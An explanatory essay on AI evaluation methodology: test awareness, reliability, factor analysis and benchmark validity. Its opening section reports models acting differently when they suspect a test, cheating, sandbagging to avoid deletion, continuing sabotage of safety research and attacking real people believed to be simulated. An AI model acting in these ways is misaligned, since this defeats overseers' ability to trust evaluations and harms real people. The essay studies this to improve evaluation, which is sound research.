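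To find out whether a model behaves differently because it believes it is being tested, researchers have to change that belief and leave the task alone. One 2025 study did this by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI models. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights september 25*, a research digest, reports that removing awareness of the test raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, while inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. In November 2026, peralice, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. It reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent of attempts, but reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days and used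 a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative.

These results suggest that tests make models look better than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite at OpenAI, where all six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective changed its performance substantially, in one direction if the stated objective was correct and in the other if it was incorrect. The gap between evaluations and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

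Evaluators can't correct for models' awareness of being tested by adding a few points to every model's rate of misbehaviour, because even the direction of the correction depends on the model and on what it infers the test is about.

### Which conclusions survive

A model's awareness of being tested most weakens the inference from good behaviour in a test to good behaviour in ordinary use. Suppose a model completes 1,000 episodes without misbehaving. If suspecting a test doesn't affect its behaviour, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that its true rate of misbehaviour under those conditions is below about 0.3 percent. If suspicion might make it behave better, and it was suspicious in 96 percent of episodes, only the other 40 are evidence of how it acts when it suspects nothing. With no misbehaviour in 40 episodes, the same calculation gives a limit of about 7 percent. Even that limit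 may be too low, because the 40 episodes that aroused no suspicion may be unusual in other ways.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They studied a hacking evaluation from July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. In replications, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, on grounds that didn't justify the conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A model that is careless about what is real will sometimes treat real targets as simulated.

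Hsu and Arnesen's results limit what can be concluded from this. If a model misbehaves partly because it has misread the purpose of the test, its failures still show that it can act that way, but their frequency may overestimate how often it would do so in real use.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for tests of ability, since recognising a mathematics test doesn't help a model solve it. A high score is usually still good evidence of ability, unless the model can use what it has recognised to find the answers, as Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp. A low score is more doubtful, because a model can fail on purpose. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

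AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage of safety research. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7 percent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent, Opus 4.6 in 3 percent and Opus 4.7 in none. AISI advises caution in reading the results because models are increasingly aware of evaluations and the tests cover a limited range of misaligned behaviour. For either reason, Opus 4.7 could have scored zero without being any safer than the others, but neither reason accounts for Mythos Preview's 7 percent.

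## Reliability and internal structure

Once evaluators have run a battery on many models, they can check how consistent the scores are and examine the battery's internal structure, meaning how results on its items relate to one another.

*Reliability* is the consistency of scores across items, repetitions or raters, whatever the scores measure. Researchers can estimate it by comparing the items with one another, comparing two halves of a test, or giving the same test twice (*Current Challenges, New Developments, and Future Directions in Scale Construction*). In the textbook *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo define reliability as the share of the variance in scores that comes from consistent differences between test takers.

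A battery needs some reliability, because scores that change at random from one run to the next can't reflect a stable attribute. Apart from sampling error, scores can't correlate with the construct, or with anything else, more strongly than the square root of their reliability, so a reliability of 0.76 limits the correlation to 0.87. The correlation with the construct can be far lower than that, because the scores may consistently measure something else.

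### What goes into alpha

The most common estimate of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which Lee Cronbach made popular in 1951. Its standardised form needs only two numbers:

alpha = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Here k is the number of items and r is the average correlation between pairs of items across the test takers. For six items with an average correlation of 0.35, alpha is 2.1 / 2.75, or about 0.76. Many researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum, so this battery would pass.

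The formula does not depend on what the items are about. Suppose that in the earlier equation, Y = λθ + γN + z, the construct θ and the nuisance factor N are unrelated, every item has the same weights, and every variable except the leftover part z is scaled to a variance of 1. The correlation between any two items is then λ² + γ². The table shows three six-item batteries in which this sum is the same.

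| Share of each item's variance from the construct (λ²) | Share from the nuisance factor (γ²) | r | Alpha | Share of the total score's variance from the construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 0.35 | 0.76 | 65% |
| 5% | 30% | 0.35 | 0.76 | 11% |
| 0% | 35% | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0% |

If the construct is arithmetic reasoning and the nuisance factor is skill at reproducing an answer template, the first battery is a reasonable test of reasoning and the third tests only formatting, but alpha does not distinguish between them.

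Alpha also rises with the number of items, and AI benchmarks often have many. With 200 items and an average correlation between items of only 0.05, alpha is about 0.91. A high alpha therefore doesn't show that the items have much in common.

Agreement between raters has the same limitation. Truong and Koyejo point out that a judge model's bias towards answers in a certain position can be perfectly reliable, so a reliability analysis would miss it. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) discusses benchmarks in which a model plays the customer. In one study of tau-bench's retail tasks, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Judges could agree completely about how an agent handled an unrealistic customer, but their scores might still be a poor guide to how it would treat real ones.

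Many evaluators don't report even this much. In a survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, Caban found 26 that reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters. He chose the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, so the proportion doesn't apply to the whole field.

### From correlations to factors

Factor analysis goes further than alpha by asking how many unobserved variables, or *factors*, could account for the correlations between scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the basic model as

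x = Lf + e

For one AI model, x is its list of test scores and f is its standing on each factor. The *loadings* in L say how strongly each factor affects each test, and e is what remains, including errors and anything peculiar to one test. A researcher uses the model in five steps:

1. Give the tests to many AI models and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests.
2. Choose the number of factors. In an exploratory analysis, every factor may affect every test. In a confirmatory one, the researcher's theory rules out some of these links in advance.
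3. Have software find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations. With a single factor and standardised scores, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 predict a correlation of 0.56.
4. Check how far the predictions are from the observed correlations. One common index of fit, the CFI, has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually call 0.90 acceptable and 0.95 good. Another, the RMSEA, measures error, and many researchers want it below 0.08.
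5. Look at the tests with high loadings and give each factor a name.

A model's good fit in step 4 can't justify the factor's name in step 5, because the fit would be the same under any name. For all three batteries in the table above, one factor with a loading of 0.59 on every item reproduces the correlations perfectly. Calling that factor "reasoning" would be roughly right for the first battery but completely wrong for the third.

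There may be no underlying factor. Truong and Koyejo describe network models, in which the items are linked directly to one another and have no common cause, and note that these can be very hard to distinguish from factor models using the data alone.

*Item response theory* applies a similar idea to single questions. Its three-parameter model gives the probability that a test taker with ability θ answers an item correctly:

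p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

The guessing parameter c is the success rate of a test taker with very low ability, which is 0.25 if there are four equally tempting options. The difficulty b is the ability at which the probability of a correct answer is halfway between c and 1. The discrimination a is how steeply the probability rises around that point. With c = 0.25, b = 0 and a = 1, the probability is 34 percent at an ability of −2, 63 percent at 0 and 91 percent at 2. If a is 3, it rises from 25 percent to almost 100 percent over the same range, so the item separates weak from strong test takers much better.

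Software estimates each model's ability and each item's parameters together from a table of right and wrong answers. The estimates can help find flawed items. For example, if strong models fail an item more often than weak ones, someone should check its answer key. But "ability" here means whatever makes a model more likely to get these items right, including any memory of them from training.

### Nonsense questions with excellent statistics

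In 2017 the psychometrician Andrew Maul tested how easily a meaningless questionnaire could produce good statistics. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias and colleagues, 2020) summarises his three studies. The first gave 400 participants a questionnaire about whether people can change their intelligence, with "intelligence" replaced by the invented word "gavagai". One item read "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". The second study used Latin-like placeholder text, and the items in the third had numbers but no words.

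| Items | Alpha | Factor analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about "gavagai" | 0.91 | Two related factors explained 99% of the variance the items shared |
| Placeholder text | 0.96 | One factor explained 92% |
| Numbers only | 0.96 | One factor explained 98% |

Scores on the gavagai questionnaire also correlated 0.41 with scores on the original questionnaire about intelligence. Maul concluded that researchers should expect good results from such methods by default with survey data, and not treat them as evidence of validity.

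Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, agree with many of his recommendations but doubt that he had measured nothing, since participants may have given "gavagai" a consistent meaning of their own. Alpha and factor analysis depend entirely on the correlations between items, so they give excellent results whenever the items are interchangeable, however people interpret them. Rhemtulla and her colleagues would have found it much more damning if items on unrelated subjects had produced the same statistics. In their experience, researchers usually have to work hard to get items that produce good statistics.

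Arias and colleagues tested both points by giving the gavagai questionnaire to 610 people and asking what they had taken the word to mean. About 81 percent had given it a meaning. Among the 77 who read it as "intelligence", alpha was 0.97 and scores correlated 0.94 with the real intelligence questionnaire. Among the 114 who gave it no meaning, alpha was only 0.55 and the correlation was 0.21. The statistics in the full sample were good largely because most people had given the word a meaning.

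That explanation doesn't work for all nonsense. In a second study, 548 people rated how well seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was 0.89, and a single-factor model fitted almost perfectly, with a CFI of 0.99. Seven real adjectives for extraversion had a similar alpha of 0.91 but a CFI of only 0.85. Further analysis suggested that three types of respondent had rated the invented words: those who tended to choose the middle of the scale, those who tended to disagree, and those who tended to answer more or less at random. The factor model fitted well even though the invented words didn't measure a trait that runs from low to high.

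A third set of questions, on deliberately unrelated subjects, showed no factor. This supports Rhemtulla and colleagues, since the methods don't find a factor in every set of questions. The methods detect whether answers correlate, which is useful, but the answers may correlate for reasons unrelated to the construct.

The real adjectives probably fitted less well because they covered several sides of extraversion, such as being talkative and energetic. The same trade-off between breadth and fit applies to AI benchmarks. If the designers of the honesty battery wrote one scene with a salesperson and produced 200 versions by changing the supplement, the items would probably correlate strongly. A set with colleagues, customers and long tasks would be less uniform but a better sample of situations in which models might lie.

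### Testing 15 questionnaires more thoroughly

If alpha is so easy to satisfy, many measures that pass on alpha should fail further tests. Ian Hussey and Sean Hughes (2020) examined this in *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*, using data from 144,496 experimental sessions. The 15 questionnaires contained 26 scales, and 88 percent of the scales looked good when judged only by whether their items were consistent with one another.

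They then required that people who retook a scale got similar scores, that the items had the expected factor structure, and that the scale worked the same way across age groups and for men and women, which psychologists call *measurement invariance*. Only one in 26 scales (4 percent) passed every test. Scales most often failed the tests that researchers reported least often.

The gap between 88 and 4 percent is good evidence that consistency is a lenient test, but weaker evidence that nearly all the scales are invalid. Any measure is less likely to pass several tests than one, and the result depends on where the researchers set the pass marks. Schimmack objects in *measurement invariance* that the researchers fitted factor models already known to be false, so the poor fit was no surprise. Another post on the same blog, *hidden invalidity of personality measures* (2019), accuses them of ignoring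 evidence that the scales agree with other measures of the same traits. Both posts are harshly worded, but their objections are reasonable. A scale whose items cover a trait broadly, as the extraversion adjectives did, can fail a simple factor model and still be useful.

In AI evaluation, tests of measurement invariance can check whether an item is equally hard for different families of models with the same overall ability. If it is much harder for one family, something besides the construct is probably affecting it, such as a prompt format that only one developer trains on.

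### An AI judge that marked models down for missing tools

In *Construct Validity of AI-Administered Cognitive Assessment*, Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026) applied these methods to the Multi-Dimensional Assessment for AI Cognition (MAAC), a battery in which one model rates another. It has nine dimensions, including Cognitive Load, Hallucination Control and Tool Execution. A judge model, DeepSeek-Chat V3, reads a response to a decision problem and gives it six ratings from 1 to 5 on each dimension. The dimension's score is the average of the six, so each rating acts as an item.

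The first problem was the format of the judge's records. In an early batch of 599 responses, some records were malformed, and others had extra fields or missing ratings. The researchers enforced the schema and collected a new batch of 300, which had none of these faults.

Tool Execution had an alpha of 0.758 in the early diagnostics, above the researchers' threshold of 0.70. But the judge was giving models low ratings for not using tools in an experiment designed without them. The ratings may have agreed with one another partly because the judge lowered several of them for this same reason.

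Ratings for Tool Execution stayed low even with the repaired records. Doleh and colleagues report an average of 3.02 out of 5 in the clean batch. They rewrote the instructions so that the judge would no longer count the absence of tools as a failure, and replaced the sixth item with one about whether the model had missed opportunities to use relevant tools. The average then rose to about 4.8.

Alpha then fell to 0.107 because almost every response now scored close to the maximum, leaving little variation for the items to share. The version with the known bias had therefore looked far more reliable than the corrected one. After further rewriting, alpha settled at around 0.79. Doleh and colleagues note that an instrument can have a well-formed JSON schema and still not be valid.

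Their paper is inconsistent about where the early figures come from. One table gives the nine early alphas for the 599 responses collected before the schema repair. Another gives the same nine values for the 300 collected after it, and attributes two of them to corrupted records, although that batch supposedly contained none. It is therefore unclear whether the 0.758 came from clean records. Either way, a dimension with a serious fault in its definition passed the consistency test.

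### What the final MAAC statistics can support

Doleh and colleagues revised the items in seven rounds. After each round, they looked for items with loadings below 0.40, studied the scores and the judge's reasoning to find out why, rewrote the items and tested them on new responses. The final version, tested on 1,774 responses, has alphas from 0.770 to 0.922. Of its 54 items, 53 reach the target loading, and eight of the nine dimensions have a CFI of at least 0.90. None of the nine meets the researchers' own limit for RMSEA, which they attribute to that index's known behaviour with small models and large samples.

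Using new responses each time was good practice, because it guards against loadings that are high by luck in one sample. It doesn't guard against raising an item's loading by changing what the item measures. For example, the sixth item for Hallucination Control originally concerned how well a response attributes its claims to sources. The researchers found this to be a different behaviour from expressing the right amount of confidence, which the other five items cover. They redefined the item twice, and its loading went from 0.169 to −0.074 and then to 0.315, still below the target of 0.40. If a later definition had reached the target, the item would have fitted the scale better, but the scale would still not have covered how well models attribute claims to sources.

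Using a single judge is a bigger limitation. If DeepSeek-Chat V3 bases all six ratings on one overall judgment of a response, the ratings will correlate strongly regardless of what the six questions are about. Adding a second judge from another developer could show whether the pattern depends on this model, although both judges might share the same bias.

The researchers also point out that scores differed clearly between simple, moderate and complex problems, which is some evidence that the ratings respond to the task. But overall scores were higher for more complex problems, and a judge that simply gave higher scores to longer or more elaborate answers could produce the same pattern. The result also comes from 594 responses rated with the original version, before the seven rounds of revision, so it isn't direct evidence about the final version.

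The final statistics support the narrow claim that this judge rates fairly consistently within each dimension when it uses these instructions. They don't show that the Cognitive Load score reflects cognitive load. Evidence that the score measures its target is especially weak for Tool Execution, because the researchers have not yet made the planned comparison with models that have tools. Doleh and colleagues call the battery ready for "baseline empirical use with documented caveats". That seems fair for further research on the battery itself, but premature for conclusions about how models think.

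### A factor that tracks model size

Developers can make a model better at almost everything by making it larger, which has no equivalent in human testing. Differences in size alone will therefore cause scores on very different tests to rise together. A factor analysis that doesn't account for size may find a "general ability" that partly reflects how many parameters each model has.

Kearns looked for this effect in the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and logic problems. The tasks range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks shared and had the highest loading on 15 of the 19 tasks. The analysis used only the scores, but a curve based on the models' parameter counts explained 47 percent of the variation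 in this factor.

Ilić and Gignac had earlier found a similar factor in a study of 591 models and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that such factors are better understood as proxies for model size.

His alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, separates size from capability in three steps:

1. A model's size affects its standing on each capability. The relation is capability = w log n + ε, where n is the number of parameters, w is the effect of size on that capability and ε is everything else, such as better training data.
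2. The capabilities affect the task scores through loadings, as in an ordinary factor model, and each task has its own error.
3. An S-shaped curve relates capability to score, as in item response theory, because scores start near the guessing rate and level off near 100 percent.

In this analysis, two models of the same size can have different capabilities, and two tasks can correlate for reasons other than size. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. Kearns links the first mainly to counting and simple parsing, the second to reasoning and judgements about things like sarcasm, and the third to keeping track of changes over several steps, an ability that appeared mostly in the largest models.

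The size term doesn't seem to have broken up the dominant factor, though. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve without size, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent, almost the same as before, so most of the change came from the third step. Size also still explains between 38 and 55 percent of the variation in each of the three new factors. Adding size improved two statistics that favor simpler models but made the ordinary fit indices slightly worse.

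A factor that correlates with model size could also be a real capability. If larger models reason better because they are larger, a good measure of reasoning should correlate with size, and Kearns also models size as affecting capability. Comparing models of similar size is more informative. When Kearns statistically removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of these correlations, and the rest could come from a general ability, training data or skill with multiple-choice questions, which all 19 tasks use.

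Kearns also tested whether the capabilities he identified predict performance on a task left out of the analysis. The average prediction error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method based on principal components, a simpler way of summarising scores. His predictions were more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

His results illustrate how little good fit tells us about which factor model is correct. He compared four versions of the model, covering every combination of including or omitting size and the curve. All four had a CFI above 0.95, even though one had a dominant general factor and another had three sizeable factors. Someone who had run only one version would have had no statistical reason to doubt that it correctly described what the tasks measure.

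### Constructs made of unrelated parts

Low consistency is not always evidence against a battery, though high consistency is only weak evidence for it. Alpha and factor models assume that the items are effects of a common attribute, but some constructs are *composites*, defined by combining several parts. Socioeconomic status, for instance, combines income, education and occupation. Someone can get a pay rise without gaining a degree, and the composite can be useful even if its parts don't correlate.

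A company might define an AI agent's "readiness for customer service" as a combination of giving correct answers, protecting personal data, replying quickly and handing difficult cases to a person. An agent could be excellent at one of these and poor at the others. If the average correlation between the four scores is 0.05, alpha is 0.2 / 1.15, or 0.17. An alpha this low would be a very bad result for a test of one attribute, but here it only shows that the four requirements are mostly separate.

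Trying to raise alpha could then make the battery worse. The usual remedy is to remove the item that correlates least with the others, which might be the one on personal data. The remaining scores would be more consistent, but they would no longer cover something the company needs to know.

MAAC's Content Quality dimension may be a composite. Its six items include factual accuracy, relevance, clarity and completeness, and a response can be clear but wrong. In the first full set of results, alpha was 0.526, which Doleh and colleagues treated as a weakness. Revisions raised it above 0.80, and one of them redefined the dimension around vocabulary, discourse and register. If Content Quality is a composite, the original alpha may have accurately reflected differences among its items, and the higher one may reflect a narrower construct.

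Designers who call a construct a composite have to justify which parts they included and how much weight each one gets, because no correlation can show that those choices are right. Rossiter (2011), writing about measures in marketing research, argues that no later statistical property can make up for a lack of content validity. This applies especially to composites.

Each part also has to be reliable on its own. A company can check this by running the same agent on the same kind of cases again, or by using several items for each part and calculating alpha within the part. If the score for protecting personal data changes at random between runs, its low correlation with the other scores may be due to noise.

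Designers should say that a construct is a composite before they see the results. Otherwise, someone whose reasoning benchmark had an alpha of 0.17 could explain away the low value by calling reasoning a composite. Designers should also report the parts separately, since two agents with the same total could have opposite strengths. For example, a fast agent that leaks personal data could get the same total as a slow one that doesn't, but it wouldn't be a substitute.

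## Agreement with other measures and with outcomes

Consistent scores and a well-fitting factor model don't show which attribute a battery measures, so evaluators also have to compare its scores with something outside it. If the battery measures honesty, its scores should agree with other measures of honesty and agree less with measures of other attributes. Psychometricians call this *convergent and discriminant evidence*. The scores should also correlate with an outcome that honesty ought to affect, such as how often a model misleads customers, which is called *criterion evidence*.

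### Two attributes, two methods

Two tests can agree because they share a format. Two multiple-choice honesty tests, for example, may rank models in the same order because some models are better at multiple-choice questions. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, therefore describe every test as a "trait-method unit", whose scores depend on both the attribute being measured and the method used. To separate the two, researchers measure at least two attributes, each with at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

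Suppose evaluators test 50 models on honesty and reasoning. They measure each attribute with a multiple-choice test and a free-text test that a judge model scores. The correlations below are invented, and the figures in brackets are the tests' reliabilities.

| | Honesty, multiple choice | Reasoning, multiple choice | Honesty, free text | Reasoning, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, multiple choice | (0.85) | | | |
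| Reasoning, multiple choice | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Honesty, free text | 0.30 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Reasoning, free text | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria:

1. Measures of the same attribute by different methods should correlate clearly above zero. Here the correlation is 0.30. With 50 models, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.53, so this is a bare pass.
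2. That correlation should be higher than the one between different attributes measured by different methods, which is 0.20. This is also a pass, but the difference is well within sampling error.
3. It should be higher than the correlation between different attributes measured by the same method. That correlation is 0.60, so the matrix fails.
4. The attributes should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researchers use. Testing this takes at least three attributes, because two have only one relation between them.

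If the effects of attribute and method are additive, subtraction gives the size of each. Tests that share neither an attribute nor a method still correlate 0.20. Sharing an attribute raises the correlation by 0.10, and sharing a method raises it by 0.40. So about 10 percent of the variation in each test's scores is specific to the attribute and about 40 percent is specific to the method. Another 20 percent is common to all four tests. It could come from a real link between honesty and reasoning, from a similarity between the two methods or from general ability, and the matrix can't show which.

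Anyone who used the multiple-choice honesty test to choose a model for conversation would therefore be selecting more for skill at multiple choice than for honesty. According to Campbell and Fiske, weak agreement across methods can mean that neither method measures the attribute, that only one does, or that the attribute isn't a single thing. The last explanation is plausible for honesty, since picking the honest option from a list may have little to do with telling an impatient customer the truth. Campbell and Fiske recommend using the matrix to decide what to fix next, such as which method to replace or which concept to define more precisely.

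"Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix" (1959) found that published correlation matrices rarely met all of its criteria for validity. In data from 1934, classmates' ratings of schoolchildren's honesty correlated 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy, but only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The test's reliability was 0.38, which limits its correlation with the honesty ratings to about 0.55. The observed 0.12 is far lower, so the classmates were probably rating their general impression of each child.

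### Reading a matrix correctly

Low correlations between different attributes are weak evidence that a battery measures what it is meant to measure unless measures of the same attribute agree. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares psychological profiles from two text-analysis tools, SEANCE and LangExtract, and finds that scores for the same trait correlate only 0.06 on average. The paper attributes this to the tools producing different absolute values, but that can't explain the result, because the correlation would still be perfect if one tool scored everyone two points higher than the other. The paper also takes the similarly low correlations between different traits as a sign that both tools distinguish the traits, but two sets of random numbers would produce the same pattern.

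Discriminant evidence applies only to the attributes in the matrix. Campbell and Fiske point out that a measure can be distinct from some attributes without being distinct from all others. For example, showing that an honesty test differs from a reasoning test doesn't show that it differs from a test of caution.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, list several weaknesses of the original method. It leaves measurement error in the correlations and has no formal significance tests, and the boundary between attribute and method is often unclear. They deal with the first two by estimating each attribute from several indicators and testing the criteria statistically. In the invented matrix, correcting for reliability raises 0.30 to 0.35 and 0.60 to 0.71, which doesn't change the verdict. Their own example uses data from 18,047 students, many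 more test takers than AI evaluators usually have. The unclear boundary isn't a statistical problem, because whether something counts as attribute or method depends on what the tester wants to measure.

### Comparing 56 benchmarks

AI benchmarks don't come in a neat grid of attributes and methods. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the matrix to the benchmarks that exist:

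1. They noted how each benchmark's paper describes what it measures and gave benchmarks with similar descriptions a shared label. Of the 56 benchmarks, 17 received one of four capability labels, such as "reasoning" or "knowledge", and 39 received one of seven safety labels, such as "refusal" or "bias".
2. They ran 53 models, from 31 model families, on up to 1,000 items per benchmark.
3. For each pair of benchmarks, they calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares the order in which the two benchmarks rank the models. They then compared pairs that share a label with pairs that don't.
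4. For 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items, they also fitted two item response models to each pair. In one, each AI model has a single ability that covers both benchmarks. In the other, it has a separate ability for each. The researchers hid a fifth of the results and checked which version predicted them better.

The researchers analysed only 48 of the 56 benchmarks, because four were so easy that they didn't separate the best models from the middling ones and another four had problems with output format. They found the format problems by comparing their rankings with HELM's published results, which covered 14 of the benchmarks and three of the models. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten of these benchmarks and 0.25 on the other four (WikiFact, Dyck, bAbI and the abstract version of Synthetic Reasoning).

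The outputs show that Llama-2-70B gave no answer on Dyck that the scorer could parse. The bAbI prompt asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 items have two-word answers such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on all 52. If the researchers had kept these benchmarks, they would have been comparing skill at following output instructions while calling it reasoning or knowledge.

This screening was necessary but coarse, because a ranking of three models has only six possible orders and some agreement is likely by chance. The other 42 benchmarks weren't in the HELM comparison, and some may have similar faults. Multiple-choice benchmarks are less likely to have them, because the model only has to name an option.

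### Labels that don't separate

Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked the models alike. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked them differently, and their average correlation was 0.29 lower. Some pairs labelled refusal, safety detection or bias had correlations near or below zero.

The capability benchmarks failed in a different way. Apart from summarisation, benchmarks with different labels agreed as well as those with the same label, and the average difference in agreement was 0.00. A model's rank on one reasoning benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a knowledge benchmark about as well as its rank on another reasoning benchmark.

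The item-level results agree. The table shows how much prediction improved, measured by AUC, when each benchmark had its own ability. AUC is the chance that the prediction is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both on knowledge | 0.002 |
| One on reasoning, one on knowledge | 0.011 |
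| Both on reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both on the same safety concept (average) | 0.032 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

A single ability accounts for scores on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark slightly better than for scores on two reasoning benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge were separate attributes that these tests could distinguish, a single ability would account for the two reasoning benchmarks better.

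These results hold for newer models as well as older, weaker ones. Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released later. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.21 in the older group and 0.38 in the newer one, and capability labels did not separate in either group.

### Shared format against shared concept

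The researchers then tested whether format matters more than subject. For the benchmarks on reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they predicted the correlation between each pair from whether the two shared a subject label and whether they shared a format. The formats were multiple choice, free text with exact matching, and free text with a judge model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with and without a judge model, the coefficient for a shared format rose to 0.526 and a shared label had no detectable effect (−0.058).

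We can't conclude from this set of benchmarks that judge models distort scores so much that the subject hardly matters, because scoring method and subject almost coincide in it. According to the paper's list of scoring methods, judge models score nine of the ten refusal measures and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. A cluster of judge-scored benchmarks is therefore also a cluster of refusal benchmarks.

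The one exception is a multiple-choice refusal test from the SG-Bench collection, which ranks models much as other multiple-choice tests do. This fits the explanation based on format, but choosing between two written options is also a different task from responding to a harmful request, and one benchmark can't separate the two explanations. Replacing the judge model for four of the benchmarks barely changed the results, which rules out an effect specific to the original judge but not one that judges share.

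The comparison of bias benchmarks is better evidence, because several of them score gender and race separately. If these benchmarks measured gender bias, a model's gender rank on one should match its gender rank on another. Instead, gender ranks matched race ranks from the same benchmark much more closely. The average correlation between different targets, such as gender and race, on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average correlation for the same target across benchmarks.

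The benchmarks differ in how they define bias as well as in format. One lowers a model's score for any gap between groups in its predictions, while another raises the score for treating groups differently when the context calls for it. A model could do well on the first and badly on the second with no measurement error in either.

### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model with poor reading comprehension or reasoning.

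To find out which group of benchmarks BBQ resembles, Desai and colleagues calculated a *relabelling statistic*:

relabelling statistic = average correlation with the proposed group − average correlation with the current group

The analysis uses the absolute value of each correlation. Moving BBQ's accuracy score from the "bias" category to "reasoning" raises its correlation with the other tests in its category by 0.15 (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23), so the score ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do. An earlier factor analysis by other researchers had suggested the same result, so this was a fair test of an existing hypothesis.

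The result matters because developers rely on BBQ scores. In the researchers' survey of recent releases, BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A new model's BBQ accuracy could rise because it reasons better, even if its biases haven't changed.

A second result of this kind is weaker. DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, had a relabelling statistic of 0.14 in favour of "knowledge". The researchers chose to test it because they had already seen its correlations with knowledge benchmarks in the same data, so their reported p-value of 0.002 makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

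Scores on over-refusal benchmarks, by contrast, follow the pattern their developers intended. These benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Developers wanted to catch a fault that refusal tests reward, and models that do better on refusal tend to do worse on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. When Desai and colleagues tried to relabel the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench as a test of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, the statistic was between −0.62 and −0.52, which strongly favours the existing label.

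OR-Bench and two similar collections also provide both kinds of score, using the same format and the same judge model. The two scores have a correlation of −0.42, whereas they would rise together if format were the main influence on them. Part of this negative correlation could come from a single tendency to refuse, because a model that refuses more often will score higher on harmful requests and lower on harmless ones. But the correlation is far enough from −1 to suggest that some models tell harmful requests from harmless ones better than others.

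### Labels, general ability and the meaning of weak agreement

All these comparisons depend on labels that the researchers assigned. Some labels are broad, and two of the groups contain benchmarks whose scores should rise with capability. The ETHICS paper describes its benchmark as a test of "basic knowledge of ethics", and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in fields such as biosecurity. If scores on these benchmarks rise with general knowledge, that supports the original descriptions and is evidence only against treating the scores as measures of ethical or unsafe behaviour. Scores on a battery of questions about whether lying is wrong would also rise with general knowledge.

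Desai and colleagues also didn't remove general ability, which they acknowledge. The standard way to do so is a partial correlation:

r(x, y without g) = [r(x, y) − r(x, g) r(y, g)] / √{[1 − r(x, g)²] [1 − r(y, g)²]}

Suppose BBQ accuracy and a reasoning benchmark correlate 0.64 with each other, and each correlates 0.80 with general ability, g. The numerator of their partial correlation is then 0.64 − 0.80 × 0.80 = 0, so they are uncorrelated after adjusting for g. BBQ accuracy would reflect general ability, and "reasoning" would be no better a name for it than "knowledge". The relabelling test can't exclude this, since the reasoning and knowledge benchmarks didn't separate from each other. Adjusting for g could matter a good deal, because Kearns found that model size alone explains part of the agreement between tasks.

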